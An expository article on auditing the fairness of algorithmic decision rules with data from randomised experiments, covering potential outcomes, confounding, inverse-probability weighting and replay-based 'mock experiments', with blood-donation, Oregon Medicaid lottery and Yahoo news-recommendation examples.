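# Evaluating the fairness of decision algorithms with data from randomised experiments

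## Decision rules, outcomes and confounding

Lenders, employers and courts use algorithms to make or inform decisions about loans, job interviews and pretrial release. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness examine whether such decisions unjustifiably disadvantage some groups. Many of their measures compare groups in an organisation's existing records, for example by the share of men and of women whom a lender approved, or by how many of each went on to repay. But the fairness of a decision depends partly on how it affects people, which is hard to estimate from ordinary records. Data from randomised experiments are better suited to this. If an experiment assigned loans, messages or training places at random, evaluators can use its data to estimate how an algorithm would affect each group, even if the algorithm has never been used.

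A blood bank ran an experiment on text messages that invited people to donate in return for a small grocery coupon. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) analyses the data, which cover 60,000 potential donors in China and 34 features of each, including age, gender, blood type and donation history. Messages and coupons cost money, so suppose the bank now wants to text only some of the people on its list.

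To choose whom to text, the blood bank needs a decision rule, which is a function D that takes a person's recorded features, X, and returns 1 (treat) or 0 (do not treat). The rule may be one line long ("text everyone who gave blood in the past year") or a large neural network. An evaluator needs only the rule's outputs. The treatment, T, is whatever the decision gives or does to a person. Here it is the text message, so T = 1 for people who got it and T = 0 for people who did not. D(X) and T can differ because a new rule may select people the bank never texted and leave out people it did. The sensitive attribute, S, is the group membership across which the evaluator judges fairness. Enouen and colleagues used gender, and also age, split into under 30 and 30 or over.

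Some fairness questions can be answered with only the decision rule and the bank's list. For example, the bank can find out whether D would text men and women at the same rate by running it over the list and counting. How the rule would affect what happens to those men and women afterwards is a question about cause and effect.

### Potential outcomes

For a donor named Mei, Y1 is what she will do if the bank texts her and Y0 is what she will do if it does not, where 1 means donating and 0 means staying at home. Statisticians call Y1 and Y0 her potential outcomes. The effect of the message on her is the difference, Y1 − Y0.

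With a yes-or-no outcome, there are four kinds of people. Some would donate whether or not they were texted, and some would never donate. Responders would donate only if texted, and a few people may donate only if not texted. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) describes the same four kinds among arrested people whom a judge must detain or release, where the outcome is a new crime. "Preventable" arrestees would offend only if released, "dangerous" ones in either case, "safe" ones in neither, and a "backlash" group only if detained. In this framework, a person's kind is fixed before the judge decides, and the decision only determines which of the two potential outcomes is observed.

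Suppose the bank texts Mei and she donates. The bank then knows that her Y1 is 1, but it will never know her Y0. She may be a responder, or she may have been going to donate anyway. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, that nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit. The bank cannot learn Y0 by withholding the message a few months later, because by then Mei has already had one message and has recently given blood. A before-and-after comparison works when nothing relevant changes in between. Holland gives the example of a light switch, for which most people would accept that assumption, and contrasts it with a child who spends a year on one arithmetic course and cannot then spend the same year on another.

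His "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect across people instead of the effect on Mei. The average effect is the average of Y1 minus the average of Y0. The first average is estimated from people who got the message and the second from people who didn't, so the reliability of the result depends on how people ended up in each group.

Potential outcomes also give a precise meaning to the result of a rule. If the bank followed rule D, a person's outcome would be

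Y_D = D(X) · Y1 + (1 − D(X)) · Y0,

that is, Y1 for everyone whom the rule selects and Y0 for everyone else. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, take the average of this quantity over the population as the usual starting point for judging a rule. For fairness, an evaluator wants such averages group by group. The notation carries an assumption, which is that Mei's outcome does not depend on whether the bank texts somebody else. A couple who always give blood together would break it. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give a case from lending, in which refusing a loan to one member of a family makes it harder for another to repay theirs.

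### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Writers on fairness use the word for claims about two distinct kinds of change, which are easy to confuse.

A rule counterfactual is about what would have happened to the same person under a different rule, such as whether Mei would have donated if the bank had chosen its recipients by some other method. An attribute counterfactual is about what would have happened under the same rule if the person had been different, such as whether the bank would still have texted Mei if she had been a man. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) use this distinction to sort the causal definitions of fairness into two families, with college admissions as their example. A definition in the first family might require,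 for example, that the college admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted. One in the second might require that the college would have made the same decisions had the applicants' race been different, allowing for the effect of race on their schooling and so on their test scores.

Rule counterfactuals consist entirely of potential outcomes. Changing the rule affects Mei only if the old and new rules give different decisions for her, and the effect is then the difference between Y1 and Y0. Enouen and colleagues distinguish the "physical" treatment, the request to donate, from the "algorithmic" treatment, the use of one rule in place of another. The experiment randomised only the text-message requests, but the bank can still use it to learn about rules because a rule affects donors only through the requests the bank sends.

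Evaluating attribute counterfactuals requires a causal model, an account of how an attribute such as gender influences each of the other features. If Mei had been a man, she would probably weigh more, and her donation history might well be different too. Changing only the gender field in her record therefore does not produce the record of the man she would have been. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes this point with a loan applicant, explaining that a test that ignores the connections between features only compares two similar records.

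We can use randomised treatment to answer questions about rule counterfactuals, but the standard definition of counterfactual fairness concerns attribute counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group, and assumes that a causal model is available. The blood bank's experiment cannot settle whether a rule meets this definition, because the bank randomised messages, not gender.

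Holland would have said that no experiment can measure the effect of a student's race or gender on a test score. In his view, schooling can cause a score, but race and gender cannot, because they could not have been different for that student. Researchers have come closer by changing the name on a job application, though this alters the employer's perception of the applicant and not the applicant's life history. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that two causal models can imply the same results for all observations and interventions but differ on which predictors are counterfactually fair.

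The two kinds of question can also have opposite answers. A bank that texts everybody makes the same decision about Mei whatever her gender, so its rule passes the attribute test. But if the message leads men to donate and has no effect on women, its results will still differ between the groups. Enouen and colleagues call the causal impact of decisions on people's lives "the only reasonable notion for measuring unfairness". That seems too strong, because a woman refused a loan because of her gender has a complaint even if the loan would have done her no good. But the method requires only that the effects of decisions are one of the things that matter.

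### Confounding

Rule counterfactuals are made up of potential outcomes, which the bank cannot reliably infer just by looking at its years of records on people it texted, because somebody chose whom to text.

Suppose that half of the people in group A and half of the people in group B are motivated to give blood, and that nobody has recorded who they are. A motivated person who gets the message donates with a probability of 40%, anyone else who gets it with a probability of 10%, and these figures are the same in both groups. (Real donation rates are far lower; round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) So far, staff have decided whom to text. They know the regulars in group A well and can tell who is keen, so 80% of the people they text there are motivated. In group B they are guessing, and they end up with 50%. For every 1,000 people texted in each group, the records then look like this:

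| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated people among the 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
| Donations from motivated people (40%) | 320 | 200 |
| Donations from the others (10%) | 20 | 50 |
| Success rate in the records | 34% | 25% |
| Success rate if selection ignored motivation | 25% | 25% |

An auditor who divides 25% by 34% gets a ratio of 74%, which is below the 80% that a US rule of thumb treats as a sign of possible discrimination. But a rule whose choices were unrelated to motivation would select half motivated people and half others in each group. Its success rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% in both groups, a ratio of 100%. The recorded figures are correct as a history of the staff's choices and their results, but wrong as a forecast of the new rule's results.

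This is confounding, which occurs when whatever decided who was treated also affects the outcome. Motivation influenced both the staff's choice and the donation, so the records mix its effect with that of the message. Confounding can also hide a gap. Suppose the message works less well in group B, with a success rate of 30% for motivated people and 5% for the others. Suppose also that the staff this time know group B better, so that 80% of the people they pick there are motivated, compared with 50% in group A. Both groups then have a recorded success rate of 25%, which gives a perfect fairness score. Under a rule that ignored motivation, the rate would be 17.5% in group B and 25% in group A, a ratio of 70%.

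The ratio in the original example is wrong because staff selected differently in the two groups. If 80% of the people they picked in each group had been motivated, both recorded rates would be too high, at 34%, but the ratio would still be correct. There is little reason to expect selection to be this even, since people who choose by acquaintance or instinct rarely know every group equally well.

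Collecting more records does not remove the bias. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025) explain in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* that a confounded estimate converges on the wrong number as the data grow. With ten million records, the auditor would be very sure of the wrong figure, 74%. Statistical adjustment would work if the bank had recorded motivation, because the auditor could then compare equally motivated people. If a factor was not recorded, the auditor has to assume that the recorded features capture it well enough, and no test on the same records can confirm that assumption.

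Replacing the staff with software does not remove the confounding either. Fernández-Loría and Provost observe that businesses often design systems that confound the data, for example by aiming advertisements at likely buyers or recommending what a website visitor was likely to choose anyway. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with higher stakes in child welfare. Hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and developers train risk scores on what happened next. If an investigation helped a family, the records contain a good outcome, so a score trained on them will underestimate the risk to similar children when nobody investigates.

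Fernández-Loría and Provost's main result is that confounded data can support decisions as good as those from a costly experiment, provided that the bias leaves people in roughly the right order. A company that only wants to reach its most responsive customers can tolerate inflated estimates for all of its customers. An auditor can tolerate less bias, because a fairness ratio depends on the level of the outcome in each group, and any bias that differs between the groups distorts the ratio.

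Data from randomised experiments avoid this problem because chance alone decided who got the treatment. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested new recommendation algorithms on a log of Yahoo visits in which the articles shown had been chosen at random. They kept only the visits in which the algorithm being tested would have picked the article that the visitor saw. Imai and Li developed statistical methods for evaluating treatment rules with experimental data, building on Jerzy Neyman's work of 1923. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) extends this work. Enouen and colleagues applied the same idea to fairness, using the blood bank's experiment as one of their test cases.

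## Why random assignment removes confounding

Suppose the blood bank flipped a fair coin for every person on its list and sent the message whenever the coin came up heads. It now has a new rule, D, which it has never used. For many people, the coin flip happened to match D's decision, either because they got heads and D would text them or because they got tails and D would not. These people form the matched subset. Within any group, such as women, the average outcome in the matched subset is an unbiased estimate of the average outcome the whole group would have had under D. "Unbiased" means that the estimates would average out at the true value if the bank repeated the experiment many times with fresh coin flips, although a single estimate can still miss it by chance.

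### The proof

Take Mei first. Her features are what they are, so D returns either 1 or 0 for her. If it returns 1, she matches when the coin lands heads, which has a probability of one half. If it returns 0, she matches when the coin lands tails, which also has a probability of one half. Nothing about Mei changes this figure, including her age, her donation history and any motivation that nobody recorded. Her potential outcomes do not change it either. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, compare a potential outcome to a person's genes. Both exist before the coin is in the air, and the coin is independent of both for the same reason. In symbols,

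P(T = D(X) | X, S, Y0, Y1) = 1/2.

The matched subset of women is therefore a random half of the women. Any fixed characteristic has the same average in a random half as in the whole, apart from chance, and Y_D, a person's outcome under the rule, is such a characteristic. The bank cannot see Y_D for everybody. It can see it for the matched women, because they received what the rule would have given them. Putting the two facts together for a group s gives

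E[Y | T = D(X), S = s] = E[Y_D | T = D(X), S = s] = E[Y_D | S = s].

The left side uses only the bank's records of outcomes, treatments, features and group membership. The right side is a rule counterfactual, the average outcome in group s if the bank had followed D. The first equality holds because a matched person's observed outcome is her outcome under the rule. The second holds because matching is unrelated to that outcome.

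Li and colleagues prove the same result for any number of options. If an experiment picks one of K options uniformly at random, each record matches with probability exactly 1/K, "independent of everything else". Yahoo's front page had about 20 articles available at any moment, so roughly one visit in 20 was kept.

Li and colleagues also checked the theory against live results. Over ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed some visitors articles chosen by a live algorithm and others articles chosen at random. Li and colleagues replayed the algorithm's choices over about 40 million events from the random traffic and obtained click rates very close to the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day. The theorem did not guarantee this agreement, because the real site broke some of its conditions. For instance, the set of available articles changed over time, and unrecorded business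 rules sometimes constrained what the algorithm could show.

### What each step assumes

The second equality needs random assignment. If staff quietly changed a few tails to heads for people they expected to donate, matching would again depend on motivation. Outsiders can sometimes check for such tampering. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012), in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, studied a lottery in which the state drew names from a list of about 90,000 people. Those drawn could apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before analysing the results, the researchers simulated the draw on a computer and confirmed that they could replicate the state's procedure to within sampling error.

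This equality holds only if the rule is fixed in advance. An analyst who has already seen the results could write a rule that repeats the coin's assignment for each person who donated and reverses it for everyone else. Every member of the matched subset would then be a donor, and the rule would score 100%, although it would be useless on a new list. A machine-learning model can produce a milder version of this error if its developers train and test it on the same records.

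The usual remedy is to train the model on one part of the data and evaluate it on the rest. Imai and Li also analyse cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. The result is then an average over the rules the learning algorithm might produce, not an evaluation of any single rule. They also point out that a rule such as "text the 20% with the highest scores" is not completely fixed, because the cut-off depends on who is in the sample. This introduces a bias, for which they derive a bound.

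The first equality needs the assumption already built into Y_D, that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Otherwise Mei's outcome in the experiment could differ from her outcome under D even though she matches, because D would text a different set of other people. The Oregon lottery had this kind of effect. Children in the households that entered were eligible for Medicaid whether or not an adult won, but *Out of the Woodwork* (Sacarny, Baicker and Finkelstein, 2020) reports that for every nine adults who enrolled because they had won, one additional child enrolled, at least temporarily. An evaluator could deal with this by treating each household as a single unit, but it is harder to group people in live systems where strangers compete for the same loans or places.

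It also requires the recorded treatment to be the one the person received. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) calls this consistency. Suppose the bank tried two different coupons during the experiment and logged both as "texted". The matched average would then describe the mixture, and the bank could not assume that the average applied to whichever coupon it used next.

The proof assumes that the bank knows everyone's outcome. If people drop out, and those who drop out differ between the treated and the untreated, the comparison can again suffer from selection bias. In Oregon, the effective response rate to the postal survey was only 50%, so Finkelstein and colleagues looked for signs of bias among the respondents. They also used hospital and credit records, which do not depend on people's willingness to answer questions.

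These requirements matter, but they mostly concern how the organisation ran the experiment, and it can often take steps to meet them. None of them requires the recorded features to capture everything that affects donation. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* also makes no assumption about how a rule was built or how accurate its predictions are.

### Unequal assignment probabilities

Enouen and colleagues write that evaluating a rule on the matched subset "is unbiased because of the randomization of the experiment". This is correct if the experiment assigns treatment by a fair coin, but otherwise it needs a correction, because randomisation alone does not make the matched subset representative.

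Suppose the bank texted 90% of its list at random. The assignment probability, which is the known chance with which an experiment gives a person the treatment, is then 90% for everybody. Now take a rule that would text half the list. Of the people it would text, 30% would donate after getting the message. Of the people it would leave out, 10% would donate anyway. The rule's true value is the average of the two, 20%. For a list of 1,000 people, the experiment would produce these results, on average:

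| | Rule would text | Rule would leave out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| People in the matched subset | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Donations in the matched subset | 135 | 5 | 140 |
| Weight for each matched person | 1/0.9 | 1/0.1 | |
| People after weighting | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Donations after weighting | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The raw matched average is 140 out of 500, or 28%. There is no confounding, because chance alone decided who got a message. But people the rule would text have a 90% chance of matching, while people it would leave out have only a 10% chance. The first group therefore outnumbers the second by nine to one in the matched subset, even though the rule divides the list equally.

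The solution is to weight each matched person by one over the probability of the assignment they received. Each of the 50 unmessaged people then stands for ten people like them, each of the 450 others stands for 1.11, and the average returns to 20%. The general formula is

E[Y_D | S = s] = E[ 1{T = D(X)} · Y / π | S = s ],

where 1{T = D(X)} equals 1 for matched people and 0 for everyone else, and π is the probability of the assignment that the person received. To see why it works, consider someone whom the rule would text and whom the experiment texts with probability p. With probability p she contributes Y1/p, and otherwise she contributes nothing, so her expected contribution is Y1. For someone whom the rule would leave out, the same argument gives Y0. Each person therefore contributes her outcome under the rule, on average, and with a fair coin all the weights equal 2.

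Two other methods give the same figure. The estimator in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* divides donations from matched people who got the message by the total number who got it, does the same for people who did not get it, and adds the results. Here that gives 135/900 + 5/100, or 15% + 5% = 20%. Li and colleagues suggest discarding records at random until each option is equally likely among those that remain. The bank would keep all 50 of its unmessaged matches and about 50 of the other 450, leaving about 20 donations among 100 people. This is also correct, but it discards about 400 usable records.

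An auditor who skips the correction can misjudge the comparison between groups as well as each group's average. Suppose the donation rates of 30% and 10% hold in each of two groups, but the rule would text 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The true averages are 20% and 14%, a ratio of 70%. The raw matched averages are 28% and about 24%, a ratio of 85%. The rule would therefore appear to meet the 80% rule of thumb when it actually falls short.

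Weighting adds the assumption that everyone had some chance of receiving each treatment, which Chen and colleagues call positivity. If the bank never texted people over 60, weighting cannot be used to estimate how they would have responded, because nobody over 60 in the experiment received a text. In a randomised trial the organisers know the assignment probabilities because they set them, whereas an analyst working from ordinary records usually has to estimate them.

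### Averages among treated people

Often the auditor wants to know only how people fare when the rule selects them. The relevant matched people are then those whom the rule would text and whom the experiment did text. In the example there are 450 of them, with 135 donations, which gives the correct answer of 30% without any weights. All 450 have the same weight, 1/0.9, and multiplying everyone by the same number does not change an average. For a group s,

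E[Y | T = 1, D(X) = 1, S = s] = E[Y1 | D(X) = 1, S = s],

whatever the assignment probability, provided that it is constant. It may even differ between the groups. If the bank texted 90% of men and 50% of women, each man would still have the same weight as every other man, and each woman the same weight as every other woman, so the two averages would both be right. The auditor would need weights only to combine men and women into one figure.

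Weights become necessary again when the assignment probability varies with some feature inside a group. Hernán and Robins show this with 20 imaginary heart patients, 12 in critical condition and 8 not. The experimenters randomly give a transplant to 75% of the critical patients and 50% of the others. Of the 13 patients who receive a heart, 7 die, and of the 7 who do not, 3 die, which makes transplants look harmful. But two thirds of the critical patients and a quarter of the others die with or without a transplant, so the operation has no effect. The treated group did worse because the design had put a larger share of critical patients in it. After weighting, the estimate is 10 deaths among the 20 patients whether everyone has the operation or nobody does.

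Similarly, when Oregon drew a person's name in its lottery, it let the whole household apply, so people from larger households had a better chance of winning. Among the winners, 66.5% came from households with one person on the list, compared with 83.6% of the losers. Finkelstein and colleagues had to adjust for household size in every analysis. An auditor using the lottery to compare ethnic groups would also have to adjust for it, since household size may be related to both ethnicity and health.

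### When people do not take up the treatment

An organisation can randomise only what it controls. Oregon could randomise the chance to apply for insurance, but it could not make people apply. About 60% of those selected sent back an application. Officials found about half of these applicants ineligible, mostly because their income was too high, so about 30% of the people selected enrolled.

Comparing winners with losers therefore measures the effect of being allowed to apply, which medical researchers call an intention-to-treat effect. A matched subset built from such an experiment likewise estimates what would happen if a rule decided who got the offer. For many audits this is the right quantity, because a deployed rule would also make offers that some people ignore. The blood bank's treatment is sending a message, so a donor who deletes it unread has still been treated.

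Redefining T as enrolment and matching on that would bring confounding back, because the lottery determined who could apply, but people's own choices and circumstances affected who enrolled. For example, the sickest may have been the most determined to fill in the forms. Finkelstein and colleagues instead used the lottery as an instrument. In its simplest form, this method divides the effect of winning by the increase in coverage that winning caused, about 25 percentage points, so the estimated effect of insurance is about four times that of winning. The method also assumes that winning affected people only through insurance. Its estimate is an average for the people whose coverage depended on the lottery, and is not a prediction for everyone a new rule might select.

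The difference between being offered a treatment and receiving it matters for fairness because groups may accept offers at different rates. Suppose a training course raises the chance of finding a job from 30% to 50% for anyone who attends, in either group. If 80% of those offered a place in group A attend but only 40% in group B, the employment rates among those offered a place are 46% and 38%. Group B's rate is 83% of group A's, although the course works equally well for both. An auditor who saw only this ratio might blame the teaching, when fewer people in group B attended, possibly because of the cost of travel.

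Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, recommends examining separately how much an offer changes take-up in each group and how much the treatment helps those who get it. One of Zhou's case studies concerns reminders to people in the United States who must renew their food benefits. Choosing whom to remind solely to maximise the overall benefit produced substantial gaps in access, because the link between how much people would gain from the benefits and whether they responded to a reminder was weaker among nonwhite recipients. Experiments that randomise advice to a judge or a doctor raise the same problem, except that the response is the professional's rather than the recipient's.

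### The motivated donors again

In the earlier example, staff could spot motivated donors in group A but not in group B, and their choices turned two equal success rates into 34% and 25%. If a fair coin toss instead decides who receives the message, motivated people are no more likely to be chosen than others in either group. With 2,000 people in each group, half of them motivated as before, the message goes to about 500 of the 1,000 motivated people and about 500 of the others. The motivated recipients make 200 donations and the others make 50, so the success rate is 25% in both groups and the ratio returns to 100%. Nobody needs to measure motivation, or even consider it, to get this result.

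In the other version of the example, where the staff's choices hid a real gap, the coin likewise recovers the true ratio of 70%.

Random assignment does not, however, make every rule look even-handed. Return to the version in which the message works equally well in both groups, and let D select everyone who gave blood in the past year. Suppose this comes to 1,000 people in each group, of whom 700 are motivated in group A and 500 in group B. The coin will have texted about half of them:

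| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated people selected by D and texted | 350 | 250 |
| Others selected by D and texted | 150 | 250 |
| Donations | 155 | 125 |
| Success rate | 31% | 25% |

The ratio is 81%, and the gap is again due to motivation. This time the gap belongs in the estimate, because D would keep selecting more motivated people in group A for as long as the bank used it. The staff's skill at spotting keen donors in group A, by contrast, would stop affecting selection once a rule replaced their judgement.

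## How a mock experiment replays a different decision rule

In a mock experiment, an evaluator replays a decision rule over the records of a randomised experiment to estimate what would have happened if the organisation had used that rule. The term comes from Enouen and colleagues, who tested many versions of a blood-donation rule that differed only in the cut-off scores for men and women. They tested every version on data from the blood bank's one experiment, without sending any new messages.

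The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze the rule. Its cut-offs and, if it is a machine-learning model, its parameters must stay the same throughout, and nobody may have chosen them by looking at the outcomes in these records.
2. Run the rule on every participant's features, as they stood before the experiment assigned treatment, and write D(X) next to T.
3. Mark a match wherever D(X) = T.
4. Give each match a weight of one over the probability of the assignment that the person received.
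5. Average the matched outcomes within each group, using the weights.
6. Attach a confidence interval to each average.
7. Go back to step 1 with the next rule.

### Ten donors

Suppose the blood bank tossed a fair coin for each of ten people and now wants to evaluate the rule "text everyone who gave blood in the past year".

| Person | Group | Gave blood in past year | D(X) | T | Match | Donated |
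|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Woman | Yes | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 3 | Woman | No | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Woman | No | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Woman | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Man | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Man | No | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Man | No | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 9 | Man | Yes | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 10 | Man | No | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

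Three women match and one of them donated, so the estimated donation rate for women under this rule is 33%. Three men match and two donated, which gives 67%. Every match has a weight of 2, so the weights cancel out of the averages.

The bank can now try the rule "text everybody" on the same records. D(X) is 1 for all ten people, so the matches are the five people the bank texted. Among them, two of the three women (67%) and one of the two men (50%) donated. These estimates include persons 4 and 8, whom the estimates for the first rule left out.

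Figures from ten people are too unreliable to act on. If the coin had landed the other way for person 1, she would have dropped out of the first matched subset, and the estimate for women would have fallen from 33% to zero. With m matches and a donation rate of p, the standard error of a matched average is √(p(1 − p)/m), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. For 1,000 matched women and a rate of 25%, the interval runs from about 22% to 28%.

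### Why the matched average is unbiased for a fixed rule

For a fixed rule and a fair coin, the matched average is unbiased as long as at least one person matches, although Li and colleagues, who call their version of the method replay, warn that the average from a finite log "may not be an unbiased estimate". Bias is a concern because the number of matches depends on the coin, which makes the average a ratio of two random quantities. Such ratios are often biased, even if the numerator and denominator are both right on average.

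To see why, take the five women and suppose that exactly three of them match. Each woman had the same chance of matching, independently of the others, so all ten possible trios were equally likely. Each woman belongs to six of the ten trios. The average of Y_D over a randomly chosen trio is therefore, in expectation, the average over all five women. The same argument works for one, two, four or five matches. If M is the set of matched people in a group of n, then for every m from 1 to n,

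E[ (1/m) Σ Y_D over M, given that M has m members ] = (1/n) Σ Y_D over the whole group.

The result is the same for every m above 0, so it also holds when m is random. When m = 0, there is nothing to average, but this happens only 1 time in 32 with five women and almost never with fifty. The argument also works for K equally likely options, since everyone then matches with probability 1/K.

The replay fails if the rule changes in response to outcomes, because the chance of a match then depends on what earlier people did. It would also fail if some assignments were more likely than others, so step 4 applies weights to correct for this.

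### Other ways to estimate a rule's value

Evaluators can combine the same records in several ways. For the ten donors and the rule "text everyone who gave blood in the past year", four estimators give these results:

| Estimator | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched average | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Weighted total divided by group size | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Imai and Li's estimator | 33% | 83% | 40% |
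| Doubly robust estimator | 28% | 76% | 37% |

The weighted total applies the earlier weighting formula, which here counts each matched donation twice and divides by everyone in the group, matched or not. For the women, this gives 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The estimate is unbiased but sensitive to how many people happened to match. If all five women had donated, it would be 6 ÷ 5, or 120%.

Imai and Li's estimator, which also gave the right answer for the bank that texted 90% of its list, is

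(1/n₁) Σ Y · T · D(X) + (1/n₀) Σ Y · (1 − T) · (1 − D(X)),

where n₁ people received the treatment and n₀ did not. For all ten donors it gives 2/5 + 1/5 = 60%. It assumes that the experimenters fixed n₁ and n₀ in advance, or that the analyst takes them as given. Its main attraction is an exact formula for the variance, S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ on average over samples, which requires no model of the outcome and no large-sample approximation.

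To estimate S₁², the evaluator lists everyone the bank texted, recording the outcome for those the rule would also text and zero for the others, and calculates the variance of the list. In the ten-donor example, the list for the five donors the bank texted is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, with a variance of 0.3. The corresponding list for the five it did not text is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, with a variance of 0.2. The variance of the estimate is 0.3/5 + 0.2/5 = 0.1, so the standard error is 32 percentage points. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.9 points, giving a 95% interval of about 58% to 62%. People whose treatment does not match the rule still affect the interval, because they are recorded as zeros.

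This estimator can also exceed 100%. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* recommends subtracting a constant from every outcome to centre the values on zero, and adding it back at the end. If the bank subtracts one half from each outcome, the estimate for the ten donors becomes 50%, the same as the matched average. Both versions are unbiased if the analyst picks the constant beforehand, but the centred one is usually less noisy.

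A doubly robust estimator adds an outcome model, g, which predicts each person's outcome from their features and treatment. The estimate is the average over everyone in the group of

g(X, D(X)) + (1{T = D(X)} / π) · (Y − g(X, D(X))).

The evaluator starts with a prediction for each person and adds the weighted prediction error for those who match. Suppose a model built on older data predicts a 60% chance of donating for recent donors who get a text and 20% for other people who get no text. Person 1 matched and donated, so she contributes 0.6 + 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.4. Person 2 did not match, so she contributes only her prediction, 0.6. The average for the five women is 28%.

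The assignment probabilities in an experiment are known, so a bad outcome model does not bias this estimate. A person matches with probability π, so on average the correction adds Y_D − g, and the g cancels out. A good model reduces the noise, because the weights multiply only its errors rather than the whole outcome. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because of a property it has with ordinary records, where analysts have to estimate the assignment probabilities. In that setting, it is right in large samples if either those probabilities or the outcome model is right.

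This guarantee requires the model to come from other data. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) has the same requirement for a simpler adjustment, which subtracts the difference between the two arms' average predictions. If the analyst chose the prediction function without access to the experiment's data, the subtracted term is zero on average because people were assigned to arms by chance alone. In *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) choose the outcome model by how much it reduces the estimated variance, and fit the assignment probabilities so that chosen features balance. Their estimator has the smallest large-sample variance in its class if the model of the assignment probabilities is correct, which a randomised trial can ensure by design.

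An outcome model may improve precision more for one group than for another. If developers trained the model mostly on men, its predictions will tend to be worse for women. The estimate for women will still be unbiased, but it will gain less precision, and the less precise of the two groups' estimates limits the precision of the ratio between them. Outcome models also help little when the outcome is rare and hard to predict, as blood donation is.

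### Rules that learn as they go

Li and colleagues designed replay to also handle the many online systems that update after every response. The evaluator feeds the log to the algorithm one visit at a time. If the algorithm picks the article that the visitor saw, the evaluator reveals whether the visitor clicked, and the algorithm updates. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the visit and the algorithm does not update.

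They prove that if the log is endless and each article was picked at random with equal probability, any particular history of T matched visits is exactly as likely in replay as in live use. With K articles to choose from, collecting T matches takes KT visits on average. If the options were not equally likely, as in the example of the bank that texted 90% of its list, the evaluator can first discard records at random, a method called rejection sampling. The evaluator keeps each record with probability π_min/π, where π is the probability of the option it was assigned and π_min is the lowest assignment probability. Unlike weighting, this leaves a sequence of real visits that a learning algorithm can process in order.

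Even so, one replay of a learning algorithm may be a poor estimate of its average performance. Li and colleagues construct an example with two articles, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody clicks. The algorithm chooses one permanently, based on a feature of the first visitor that is as random as a coin toss. Its average score over many runs is 0.5, but any single run scores 1 or 0, regardless of the log's length. For a fixed rule, however, they prove that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records.

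Estimates for common learning algorithms varied much less in practice. The researchers replayed three of these algorithms 100 times each on random halves of a log of over 4 million visits. The standard deviation of the estimated click rate was about 2.4% of its mean for one algorithm and below 1.5% for the other two.

In practice, replay also gives the algorithm less experience than it would have in live use. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, compare this to running time too fast, by a factor equal to the number of articles. In one of their simulations, with ten articles and 20,000 visits, replay shows an algorithm's performance after only about 2,000 steps. This favours simple algorithms that learn quickly over better ones that learn slowly. A longer log does not help if the articles keep changing,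 since a news story may stay on the site for only a few hours or days, and the extra visits concern other stories. Nicol and colleagues think this lack of experience is the most likely reason an algorithm that ignored visitors' features won a public contest judged by replay.

To fix this, they draw records from the log at random, with replacement, until the new log is K times as long. Replay then yields about as many matches as there were visits in the original log. Each record appears K times on average, so they add a little random noise to the features to stop the algorithm from memorising them. This method was more accurate than plain replay in their tests on synthetic and Yahoo data, but its estimates are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

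An auditor can avoid these problems by taking a snapshot of a learning system and evaluating it as a fixed rule. The result then applies to the snapshot, and the system may treat the groups differently after its next update.

### The tests at Yahoo

The Yahoo comparison of November 2009, described earlier, nearly met the conditions for a fixed rule. Li and colleagues listed the article that the live system had ranked best in each five-minute period, then replayed that list over the random visits. With roughly one random visit in 20 matching, the log would yield about 2 million matches.

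People on the live site might see the same winning article several times and might be less likely to click on it each time, whereas visitors in the random group usually saw a different article. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of one article by the same person as a single view. The close agreement with live click rates came after this adjustment, and for individual articles it covered only those with more than 20,000 live views. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of matches, as the theory predicts.

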